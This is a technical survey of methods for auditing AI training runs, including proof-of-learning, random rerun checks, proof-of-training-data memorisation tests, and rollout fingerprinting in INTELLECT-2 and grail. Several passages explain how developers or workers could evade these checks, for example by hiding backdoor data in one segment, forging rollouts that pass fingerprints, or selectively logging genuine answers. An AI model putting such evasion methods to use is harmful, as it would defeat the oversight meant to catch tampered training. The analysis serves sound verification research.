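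*Verde* (2025) avoids the need for rounding logs by making every machine perform the arithmetic operations in the same order. This made training a Llama model with a billion weights take 1.6 times as long. Unlike the 64-bit method, this approach also works in the low-precision arithmetic that developers commonly use to save memory and time.

### Finding the disputed step

When re-running training reproduces the weights exactly, an auditor can also check them by comparing hashes. Jia and colleagues decided against storing their checkpoints as hashes because an auditor cannot use hashes to measure how close two versions of the weights are. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots match, the audit is over; otherwise, the two sides search for where their runs diverged.

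Suppose a run has 1,000,000 steps, both sides hash the weights after every step, and the developer added an unlogged rollout to the batch at step 700,000. Padding the list of hashes to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries gives a tree with 20 levels below the root. In each round, the developer reveals the two hashes below the one in dispute, and the auditor compares the left one with its own. If they differ, the search continues on the left; otherwise, it continues on the right.

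| Round | Steps under the left hash | Do the hashes match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | yes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | no | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 524,289 to 655,360 | yes | 655,361 to 786,432 |

Each round halves the range, so 1,024 steps remain after ten rounds and one remains after 20. By then the developer has sent 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Both sides agree on the weights after step 699,999 and disagree on the weights after the next step. A judge can load the agreed weights, run step 700,000 on the declared batch and check whose hash matches the result. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and an auditor that raises a false alarm also loses.

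If a full rerun ends at exactly the released weights, that is strong evidence that the logged data was used and that the log is complete, because training on any unlogged data after the declared starting point would almost certainly have changed the weights. The rerun doesn't show where the rollouts came from, since the auditor uses each logged batch without checking how it was produced.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The search saves work for the judge, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. The developer has to show the auditor the data and the weights, and Srivastava and colleagues note that a company with a secret model could use only auditors it trusts with the weights. They did not test training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models.

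### Making cheating unprofitable

If repeating the whole run is impractical, the auditor can rerun a random sample and set the payments so that cheating loses money. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme for blockchains, shared ledgers on which people are paid for computing work. Random seeds from the ledger determine the batches, so the developer cannot choose the batches or submit a model it trained earlier. Because the seeds are fixed, the auditor can require the rerun to match the developer's results exactly, or almost exactly if the machines differ. The auditor chooses which stages of training to rerun only after the developer has published a hash of the weights from the end of each stage.

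Suppose that honest training costs $1,000, spread evenly over 1,000 stages, that the reward is $2,000 with no fine for cheating, and that the auditor reruns ten stages, or 1% of the training work. An honest developer profits by $1,000. A developer that skips one stage saves $1 but has a 1% chance of losing the reward, which costs it $20 on average. If it skips half the stages, it saves $500 but passes only about once in a thousand attempts, so it loses about $498 on average. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the number of stages checked needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total, and that with a moderate fine a constant number is enough.

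But if payments deter all cheating, an auditor can save money by approving everything without checking it. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the developer hide flags in the run. A flag is a stage trained with one of two alternative seeds. Auditors earn a reward for each flag they identify and lose money for each wrong answer. Because there are two kinds of flag, an auditor who guesses will be wrong half the time.

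In experiments with two image classifiers, 1,000 stages and five auditors per task, every attack that affected all stages failed, even when each auditor checked only one stage. Attackers who trained some stages honestly sometimes passed, depending on the settings. *SEDULity* (2025) uses a similar system in which a committee reruns random stages and compares hashes. If one member finds a bad stage, the others rerun it too.

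These calculations assume that developers cheat to save on computing. A developer that hides a batch of exam problems in its training data might gain far more than the reward at stake. If the batch affects only one stage in a thousand, ten random checks will miss it 99% of the time. Fines would have to reflect what the developer gains from cheating, which an auditor may not know.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested random checks on a larger set of dishonest runs. In this system, a scientist publishes a training plan on a ledger before starting, then publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints at the end of each epoch. A second scientist, the auditor, trains a reference model under the same plan and checks the submitted run in two ways. A statistical program compares summaries of the gradients at each step with those from the reference run. The auditor also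 picks ten segments of 50 steps at random and reruns them.

To check these reruns, the auditor divides the distance between the rerun weights and the recorded ones by the distance the weights moved during the segment. It then compares this relative error with the errors from honest reruns of its own reference model, allowing a generous margin.

The main experiment covered 1,620 runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some runs had randomly reversed gradients, corrupted training data or fabricated stretches. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. It also rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of the image classifier, but none of the other two networks.

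The statistical program was no use against fabrication. A forger can copy real gradient statistics from an earlier part of the run and add a little noise, and none of the statistical detectors in the study did much better than a coin flip at telling the result from an honest run. Only the reruns caught these forgeries. If a fraction s of the run is fabricated, k random segments all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − s)ᵏ, provided that any fabricated segment fails when rerun. For ten segments, the results were close to this formula:

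| Share of the run fabricated | Expected to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the random draws missed the fabricated part. In the other, the auditor drew a segment in which the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine, and the segment's error of 0.58 was under the threshold of 0.65. The threshold was loose because this network's calculations did not repeat exactly on a GPU. Raising the number of segments drawn to 29 would catch at least 95% of runs with a tenth of their steps fabricated.

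Rerunning ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor has to train its own reference model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs forged to pass the reruns, and they did not use a real ledger. They also point out that a developer could log one run and submit the model from another, because the protocol does not check that each segment starts where the previous one ended. An auditor could check this by comparing the checkpoint hashes, as with the CartPole log.

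Random checks are much less likely to catch a small change. In these experiments, a scientist who tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. That chance equals the share of segments the auditor reruns, so a 95% chance of catching one altered segment requires rerunning 95% of the training.

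## Proof-of-training-data and why it stops short of reinforcement learning

Re-running part of a training run shows that a declared batch leads from one checkpoint to the next, but other batches may lead there too. Proof-of-training-data is an attempt to rule out those other batches. It makes the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the dataset itself, so that a later edit to the dataset invalidates the whole log. It also includes a test that takes little compute to run on every segment of a run. This test relies on language models briefly memorizing the text they have just trained on. Both methods were designed for a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning most of the data does not exist when training starts.

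### From the training transcript to the true dataset

The problem comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for policing large training runs. Shavit suggested that AI chips should record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. An inspector who found such a hash would ask the developer for a training transcript that accounts for it, T = {M, D, W}. M is everything needed to repeat the run except the data, such as the settings and random seed. D is the sequence of data batches, and W is the set of saved checkpoints. The inspector could then check the transcript against the rules, which might limit how much reinforcement learning a code-writing model receives.

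Proof-of-learning only has to make forgery more expensive than honest training, because a thief then gains nothing by forging. Shavit assumed a more determined cheat, a developer hiding a forbidden run. This developer might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run for a false transcript, and has the true one to work from. Shavit's definition therefore sets a minimum time for any successful forgery, which should be as long as possible. It counts a transcript as false if the data or settings differ from the real ones by more than a set amount.

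*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter target for the data. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset D* and obtains weights W*. A valid protocol must accept the honest transcript with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, every transcript with a dataset D ≠ D* that any computationally feasible adversary could produce. Changing a single item makes D different from D*, and a forgery counts however much computation it takes, as long as it is feasible. The target is easier than Shavit's in one respect, because the auditor no longer has to verify the settings.

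Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet this definition. A government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, so an audit has to use much less than training does. They accept that such an audit will almost certainly miss a change to a few items and concentrate on catching larger changes.

Choi and colleagues first split the task into two conditions, uniqueness (no second dataset would produce the same weights through honest training) and faithfulness (the checkpoints really came from the declared data). A developer could violate uniqueness without faking any training steps, for example by declaring that its finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Inventing checkpoints would violate faithfulness. In the published version of their paper, they replaced the two conditions with four attacks: finding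 a second valid dataset, skipping declared data, adding undeclared data, and joining checkpoints from different runs.

### A seed that depends on the data

To protect uniqueness, the developer has to compute its random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the data items, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the developer chooses, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators turn s into the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the items. The developer holds out the last items in that order and uses them only for testing.

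If the developer later changes one bit of d₃, H(d₃) becomes a completely different value, which changes the outer hash's input and therefore s. The generators turn the new s into starting weights and an order that have no useful relation to the old ones. An auditor needs only the hashes of the items to recompute s and check the declared starting weights and order.

The seed rule defeats Thudi and colleagues' edited logs, which replaced training batches but left the checkpoints unchanged. The edited dataset requires different starting weights, so the log fails at its first checkpoint. The forger would have to retrain from those weights and would probably end up with a different model.

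The rule also makes it hard to design data for a particular effect. Someone who knows the current weights can construct a batch that pushes them in almost any direction. But the developer has to fix every item before it can compute the starting weights, so it cannot know what the weights will be when training reaches a given item. It could try other datasets, but each would produce unrelated starting weights and a new data order. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make items that would have a chosen effect at whatever weights the run reached.

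All this assumes that different starting weights lead to different final weights, which is not always true. A one-layer linear model ends up near the same weights from any start, so a developer could alter the data, accept the new starting weights and still finish close to W*. For deeper networks, Choi and colleagues give an informal argument. Reordering the b units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives b! networks that behave identically but have different weights. Training could end near any of them, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to a particular one. The argument requires the reordered networks' weights to be far apart, and Choi and colleagues leave open when that holds.

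### Testing what the model remembers

A developer that follows the seed rule can still invent checkpoints. Re-running training would expose them, but an auditor can afford to do that for only a few segments. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs no training. They define the memorisation of an item d at weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The useful quantity is how much M jumps during the segment that ends at checkpoint Wᵢ:

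Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

For example, suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.32 to 3.30 during a segment, and the loss on one declared item falls from 3.31 to 3.10. The item's memorisation rises from 0.01 to 0.20, a jump of 0.19. An item the model did not train on would typically have a jump near zero.

An auditor can use these jumps to check the order of the data. The auditor samples 100 items from a declared segment and counts how many have a jump larger than the training set's median. If the declared order is false, about 50 should exceed the median, and a count of 70 or more would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

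A second test estimates how much declared data the developer skipped. The auditor finds the value that separates the lowest 10% of jumps among the held-out items from the rest, and then works out what share of the declared items fall below it. If the developer trained on everything it declared, very few do. If it skipped half of the segment, the skipped half behaves like held-out data, so about a tenth of it, or 5% of the segment, falls below the line. Dividing this share by the 10% for held-out data gives a ratio λ of at least 0.5. In general,

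λ = (share of declared items below the line) / (share of held-out items below it) ≥ share skipped,

apart from sampling error. A low λ therefore clears a segment. A high λ does not prove cheating, because items that the model did train on can also have small jumps, but it tells the auditor which segments to re-run.

### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each of the 18 segments covered about 490 million tokens. On average, the model's memorisation of a segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. The effect was clearer in the model with one billion weights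 than in the one with 70 million, and it weakened towards the end of training, when updates are smaller. Sampling 1% of the data was usually enough to detect the effect.

Later work supports the idea that models keep a trace of the order of their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six, the probability the model gave a text correlated with how late the original model had seen it, with a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁸ or less.

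The memorisation tests detected several kinds of false transcript. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another, the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data before the join. A forger can disguise the large jump in the weights at a join by inserting fake checkpoints that are weighted averages of the two ends. The tests detected these too, because none showed the usual memorisation of the segment before it. The λ test distinguished honest segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data, although its estimates were too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model.

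The tests take little compute. For each segment, the auditor computes the loss on four samples, each equal in size to 1% of the segment: the declared items at two checkpoints, some held-out items, and some items from the rest of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same item, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training. Re-running suspicious segments takes additional compute.

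Undeclared data is the main weakness, because an auditor cannot measure how well a model remembers data the auditor doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either web text (50% more data) or GitHub code (5% more data) to single segments of the GPT-2 run, and the memorisation test detected neither. The auditor could still find the affected segments because the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running those segments with the declared data gave different weights. A developer could avoid the extra movement by leaving out as much declared data as it added, but the λ test would then flag the segment. It might also avoid the movement by secretly lowering the learning rate, which Choi and colleagues did not test.

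These checks miss a small addition to one or two segments unless the auditor happens to re-run a segment that contains it. Suppose a developer secretly adds 500 exam problems of 200 tokens each. That is 100,000 tokens, or 0.02% of one GPT-2 segment. The smaller of the two additions in the experiment was about 250 times as large. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. Liu and Sharma (2026) used the method as a baseline for their own system in *Training Witnesses*, and it could not reliably detect added data.

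As in proof-of-learning, the auditor has to see the data, weights and code. Shavit proposes that the developer first hand over hashes of the transcript, then later load the real files onto an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. These computers check the files against the hashes, run the tests and report only whether the files passed. The auditor then learns little about the data, but someone has to build and guard the computers.

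### Fainter traces in reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to online learning, where data arrives during training, or to reinforcement learning, because the data is unknown in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limitation. The protocol needs the data in advance because of the seed. The memorisation tests need only a log of the data, which a developer can write during training, but the tests have a different problem with rollouts.

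In ordinary language-model training, every item is a text that the model learns to predict, so the loss on it should fall. Reinforcement learning makes some rollouts more likely and others less likely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set out how this works in GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm weights each answer by its advantage:

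advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An auditor who averaged the memorisation jumps of all eight might get zero, or even a negative number, although the developer trained on all of them. If all eight answers had received the same reward, their advantages would be zero and they would leave almost no trace.

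An auditor who knows the rewards could check whether an update made successful rollouts more likely and failed ones less likely. This seems promising because the auditor would have checkpoints from before and after the update, but Choi and colleagues did not test it. Researchers have instead studied the harder task of telling from the finished model whether a particular problem was in its training set.

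Studies have found much weaker traces of the training data after reinforcement learning than after ordinary training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared a model that learned to reproduce worked solutions with one trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems, and found a far stronger trace in the model that learned from the solutions. The reward used in reinforcement learning did not use the text of the reference answer, so the model never learned to reproduce it.

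Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured how well several tests could tell training problems from others in eight models. They scored each test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training problem above a random problem from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. A test based on the likelihood of the text scored 0.60 on average, and their own test scored 0.70. Their test samples many solutions to the same problem from the model and measures how similar they are, because a model's solutions to problems it has practised tend to settle into a few patterns.

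Liu and colleagues reached about 0.8 by comparing the finished model with the version from before reinforcement learning, measuring how much its success rate on each problem had changed and how far its answers had shifted. The test worked poorly on problems that the earlier model could already solve, because it had little left to learn from them. A score of 0.8 could help an auditor who has thousands of problems to compare, but it is weak evidence about any single problem. These tests also only identify problems, and a training log has to account for the specific rollouts that the model learned from.

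### Seeding one batch at a time

A more basic difficulty is that the developer needs the hashes of all the data to compute the seed s. In reinforcement learning, the last rollout depends on the weights at that point, which depend on every earlier update and therefore on the data order that s is supposed to set. The developer would have to finish training before it could compute the seed it needs to start. Shavit had already seen this problem when he suggested that developers commit to their data before training, and wrote that it was not obvious how to extend this to online reinforcement learning.

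Choi and colleagues offer a version for data that arrives in stages. When each dataset Dᵢ arrives, the developer computes a new seed, uses it to order the items in Dᵢ, and trains on them. They require each dataset to be large enough that the developer cannot find a seed for a particular order by trial and error. One could try treating each batch of rollouts as one of these datasets. The current policy would generate the rollouts, the developer would hash them, and the resulting seed would set the data order for the next few updates.

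Size is the easiest condition to meet. If the developer trains on a batch of eight rollouts in two updates of four, there are only 70 ways to choose the first four, so it can get the split it wants by trying about 70 values of s_rand. With 1,024 rollouts in two updates of 512, there are about 10³⁰⁶ splits and only 4.3 billion values of s_rand, so a search for a particular split will almost certainly fail.

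But the order has to affect the result. If the developer uses the whole batch for a single update, the algorithm adds up the gradients of all the rollouts, so their order makes no difference beyond rounding errors. The memorisation test for order also needs at least two checkpoints per pass through a dataset. A run with 1,000 batches would need at least 2,000 checkpoints, and Shavit notes that one checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

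Separate seeds for each batch are also much less effective at exposing later edits. With a fixed dataset, changing one item changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. Reinforcement learning of a language model usually starts from a pretrained model, whose weights the new seeds do not affect. Each seed depends only on its own batch and s_rand, so an edit to the fifth batch does not change the order of the sixth. The developer could fix this by also using the previous seed to compute each new one, so that an edit would change the order of every later batch. The seeds would then form a hash chain, but a developer that publishes a root after every batch already gets most of the same protection.

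The most serious problem is that the developer knows the current weights when it records each batch. With a fixed dataset, the seed rule works because the developer has to choose the data before it learns the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer could write false rollouts that push the current weights in a direction it likes, hash them and follow the resulting order faithfully. The random order would be only a small obstacle, since the weights usually change little within one batch and the combined effect would be similar in any order. The developer could also test a false batch, see its effect on the model and try another. Each attempt would take only a few updates, rather than the whole training run it would take with a fixed dataset.

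A developer could also bias training using only genuine rollouts. It could generate 10,000, keep the 1,024 that suit it and discard the rest, and the logged rollouts, seed, order and checkpoints would all be correct. Some selection is normal in training. Liu and colleagues describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops problems on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because the model learns nothing from them. An auditor would therefore need to know the selection rule in advance and see a record of the discarded rollouts, or at least a commitment to them.

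Before training starts, a developer can still commit to the starting model, the problems and their order, the environment, the program that assigns rewards, the selection rule and the random seeds for generating text. If the calculations are exactly repeatable and the environment does not depend on the outside world, these choices determine every rollout before any is generated, so the developer could not pick convenient ones. But committing to the problems and seeds does not prove that the policy produced the answers in the log, so the auditor would have to check how the rollouts were generated as well as the training on them.

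## Checking generated rollouts in INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0

Two reinforcement learning projects, INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, checked during training where their rollouts came from. They needed these checks because strangers generated the rollouts on their own computers and earned rewards for valid work. These strangers could profit by running a smaller model than the required one or by picking the easiest problems.

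The company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, in May 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how three groups of machines shared the training. Workers, which anyone could contribute, downloaded a recent version of the policy and generated rollouts. Validators checked the rollouts, and a training cluster used the accepted ones to update the policy. Prime Intellect trusted the validators and the training cluster but not the workers. For each round of training, the workers generated 16 answers to each of 256 maths and programming problems. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the policy.

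### Fingerprints of hidden states

When a language model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. The hidden state depends on the model's weights and all the text so far, so a validator with the same weights can run a finished rollout through the model and compare the resulting hidden states with the worker's.

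Storing all the hidden states would take 8,192 bytes per token for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A cryptographic hash would be short, but it would require an exact match, and different GPUs round differently. TOPLOC, a method introduced by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), uses a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. For every 32 tokens, the worker keeps only the 128 numbers furthest from zero, which rounding errors affect least. Storing each number with its position would take 6 bytes. Instead, the worker treats each position and its number as a point, finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, much as a straight line passes through any two, and stores its 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. The whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the hidden states would need.

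The validator finds the 128 largest numbers in its own hidden states and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. Computers store such numbers as a power of two and a multiplier. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers of two differ, or if the multipliers differ too much on average. In tests, honest and dishonest workers fell well to either side of this limit:

| What the worker did | Powers of two that differed, out of 128 |
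|---|---|
| Ran the right model, on various GPUs and software | at most 28 |
| Added a short instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Ran a different model | at least 125 |

Checking a rollout can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator already has the finished text and can process all of it in one pass. A worker has to generate one token at a time, and its GPU reads the model's weights from memory again for each one. In INTELLECT-2, making the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute, and Prime Intellect penalised and expelled workers whose files failed. By comparison, an auditor who re-runs a training step has to do as much work as the developer did.

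Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder for TOPLOC to detect than a different model, and consecutive checkpoints in reinforcement learning differ only by slight updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a typical step leaves about 99% of the weights unchanged at the precision used for generating text. A fingerprint may therefore show which model generated a rollout but not which checkpoint. INTELLECT-2's workers used weights from at least two rounds earlier, because sending them 62 GB of new weights took 14 minutes on average. A log of such a run would have to record both the checkpoint that generated each rollout and the checkpoint that was trained on it.

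### Assigning problems and checking answers

Workers on INTELLECT-2 could not choose their own problems. Each worker computed a random seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

The seed determined which problems the worker received. For example, a worker with address 1,000,003 (real addresses are much longer) that had already made two submissions in step 12 would get the seed 1,000,003 × 12 + 2 = 12,000,038. The validator repeated the calculation and rejected the file if its problems did not match. Skipping a hard problem would not have helped, because the submission count rose only when the worker submitted something.

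The seed fixes the problems but not the random draws that pick each token of the answer. A worker could answer the same problem 100 times and submit only selected answers, and those answers would still have valid fingerprints. Strangers had little reason to do this, since it would have multiplied their costs.

Those generating the answers had a reason to cut them short, because long answers take more compute. Validators therefore required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to finish with the end-of-text token. If it finished with that token, the policy had to have given the token a probability above 0.1.

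Rewards had weaker protection. The workers themselves ran the code that the model wrote, and the validators checked only that the reported rewards were within set bounds. A worker that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would have passed.

### The grail proof

Covenant AI built grail-v0 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing work. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a run that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems for 100 windows of about six minutes each. The model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 12.7% to 47.6%.

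The grail proof reduces each hidden state to a single number, called a sketch. The worker takes the 32 numbers in the hidden state that are furthest from zero. It replaces each with a whole number from −15 to 15 that gives its rough size on a logarithmic scale, so small rounding errors usually make no difference. It then multiplies each whole number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the results. For example, with three numbers instead of 32, multiplying the values 12, −9 and 7 by the coefficients 50, −20 and −101 would give 600 + 180 − 707 = 73.

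A sketch takes 4 bytes per token, half of TOPLOC's average. The coefficients come from public randomness, so the validator can compute the same sum with its own copy of the model. It accepts sketches within 50 of its own result for the earliest tokens and allows a little more for later ones because rounding errors build up.

Templar Research calculates that a forgery has about a 2⁻¹⁴⁸ chance of succeeding, or 148 bits of security. In its calculation, the largest possible sum is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, so a sketch can have any of 121,921 values from −60,960 to 60,960. A tolerance of 100 in each direction allows 201 of these values, or 0.16%. The validator checks 16 positions, so the chance of passing is (201/121,921)¹⁶.

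The multiplication is right, but it assumes that all values are equally likely and that the 16 guesses are independent. Sums of many random terms cluster around zero. Even if all 32 numbers are at their maximum size and the coefficients are spread evenly over their range, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 6,200. A worker that always answered 0 would then be close enough about 1.3% of the time and would pass at all 16 positions with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Hidden states from the same text may also resemble one another, which would make forgery somewhat easier. Guessing would still be hopeless, but workers can cheat in other ways.

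### Text that the model read but did not write

A model computes hidden states for any text it is given, whoever wrote it. A worker can therefore have a small model write the answer, run that text through the correct model in one quick pass, and make a valid fingerprint from the hidden states. The validator performs the same calculation and gets nearly the same numbers, so the answer passes the fingerprint check, as would a solution that an employee wrote by hand.

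Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Templar Research encountered it early in grail's deployment, along with a subtler trick in which workers changed the first few tokens of an answer to insert the solution or a shortcut. The answers then became much shorter because the model no longer had to work out the solution.

Both projects therefore also had validators compute the probability that the correct model gives each token in a rollout. Sampling from the correct model rarely picks a token with a probability near zero, but a smaller model picks such tokens more often. INTELLECT-2's validators looked for a cluster of them. Templar Research tried several statistics and found the 10th percentile of these probabilities the most useful. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the 100th-lowest probability. Templar's validators computed the percentile for the whole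 rollout to catch a change of model, and separately for the opening tokens to catch inserted answers.

Honest rollouts sometimes fail the probability test, so a worker was banned for failing it only if a significant share of its sampled rollouts failed. A single failed sketch led to a ban of about two hours. A worker that rarely cheated on the probability test could therefore avoid a ban. The test is also designed to find unlikely tokens, so a patient forger could use the correct model to find likely ones and steer the answer wherever several continuations were plausible.

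Validators on grail-v0 also recomputed the rewards, which INTELLECT-2's did not, and confirmed that each worker used the prompts it was assigned. As with environment replay, anyone who has the answer and the grading program can recompute the rewards.

The developer trained on each window's rollouts while the validators were still checking them, so a dishonest worker could affect one window of training before being banned. Templar Research accepted this because it did not destabilise learning in its experiments. A training log for such a system would have to show which rollouts failed their checks after the model had trained on them.

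### Later versions of grail

Miahi and Belilovsky used the grail proof in runs with two models of 7 billion weights, one for maths and one for programming. Over three runs of each model, accuracy rose by an average of about 50 percentage points. The developer sent the workers only the changed weights, which averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and a checksum for the complete set.

This could also help an auditor, who needs the right checkpoint to check each rollout. A thousand full checkpoints of this model would take 14 TB, but one full checkpoint and 999 updates of this size would take about 122 GB. The updates contain only the low-precision weights used for generating text. Re-running a training step would also require the full-precision weights and the optimiser's internal state.

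*feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (erfanMhi, 2026) describes a new version of the proof, released in April 2026. The old version ranked the numbers in a hidden state by size before multiplying them by the coefficients. If rounding made two similar numbers swap places, each got the other's coefficient and the sketch changed. The new version orders them by position. It also uses only 16 numbers, checks 32 positions and accepts sketches within about 6,000 of the validator's value. This tolerance is based on measurements at 545 million positions across six models and three types of GPU.

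The release notes give the chance of forgery as about 10⁻¹⁶⁷, which seems far too low. one-covenant's *grail*, the project's code page, shows that sketches are computed modulo 2,147,483,647. If they were spread evenly over those values, the chance of passing at 32 positions would be about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. But the notes mention no change to the range of the coefficients or the size scale. If both are the same as in grail-v0, the sum of 16 terms is always within 30,480 of zero, and its standard deviation is at most about 4,400. A worker that always answered 0 would then pass more than 80% of the individual checks, and would pass all 32 about once in 500 tries if the positions were independent.

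Such a worker would still have to pass another check. Workers report the probability of each token, and the validator compares 32 of these with its own figures. The rollout passes if the median difference is at most 10%. In 430,650 honest trials, the largest median difference was 6.6%, so none failed. A worker that never ran the correct model would probably fail, but one that generated the text with another model could still get the right probabilities by running that text through the correct model afterwards.

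The release also fixed two faults that had penalised honest workers. When a worker left out a group of rollouts, the validator's seeds shifted by one place and no longer matched the worker's problems. The probability test had ignored settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the developer now publishes these settings with each checkpoint.

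Covenant AI has since left Bittensor after a dispute with one of the network's founders, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* lists grail among the three projects Covenant AI had operated there.

### When the auditor distrusts the developer

These checks protect an honest developer from dishonest workers. In an audit, the developer itself is under suspicion, and it normally controls the workers, the validators and the training cluster. Approval from its own validators would be weak evidence, so the auditor has to run the checks. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes one possible approach, in which any participant can check a model's outputs using Merkle commitments and random sampling, with about 1% overhead. The auditor of a private model would also need access to its weights and rollouts, unless the developer could run the checks inside a zero-knowledge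 proof.

The auditor must also know that it has received the weights the developer used at the time. INTELLECT-2's workers compared the SHA-256 hash of each checkpoint they downloaded with one from the training cluster. This was meant to catch corrupted downloads, but it also gave many outsiders the hash of each checkpoint, and any who kept it could have detected a later substitution. A private developer would have to publish a commitment to each checkpoint before using it to generate rollouts. engy, a service that runs public models and checks them with TOPLOC, publishes a Merkle root for each model's weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes committing to both the weights and the hidden states, so that an auditor can check a few proofs without replaying the whole model.

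The choice of hash also depends on whom the auditor distrusts. Grail's April release switched from SHA-256 to xxh3-128 for hashing checkpoints because xxh3-128 is about ten times as fast. It detects accidental damage well, but it is not designed to stop someone from deliberately constructing two files with the same hash. The faster hash is reasonable when workers trust the developer, but an auditor should insist on a cryptographic one.

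Fingerprints are much less useful in an audit. They mainly stop workers from saving money by running a cheaper model, but the developer being audited already has the right model. A developer that wants to train on text from a rival's model can run that text through its own policy and produce valid fingerprints much faster than it could generate new rollouts.

Token-probability tests are more robust because an auditor with the weights and the tokens can run them independently. They might well expose a large amount of text copied from another model. But the developer could run the same tests privately and revise the text until it passed.

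No probability test would reveal that the developer had selected among genuine answers. Suppose the policy solves a programming problem in a quarter of its attempts. The developer generates 160 answers, of which about 40 are correct, and logs only four correct ones that use its own cloud service and 12 wrong ones that do not. Training on these would teach the model to favour the service. Yet the policy wrote every logged answer, the rewards are accurate and the logged success rate is still a quarter. Committing to the random seeds in advance could prevent this, although the auditor would have to allow for rounding differences that occasionally change a token.

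Grail-v0's workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the developer could use, and the developer routinely kept only the groups that ranked highest for rewards and variety. An auditor would need the discarded rollouts to repeat this filtering.

Task assignment still works when an auditor is checking the developer, if the randomness comes from a source the developer doesn't control. With INTELLECT-2's formula, a developer that controlled all the workers could keep creating node addresses until it got the problems it wanted. Grail instead combines a hash from the blockchain with numbers from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random values. If the developer also commits to the list of problems beforehand, the auditor can work out which problems the developer should have used in each window.

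Recomputing rewards works almost as well against a dishonest developer as against a dishonest worker. The auditor needs the answers, the problems and a grading program that the developer committed to before training, but not the model's weights.

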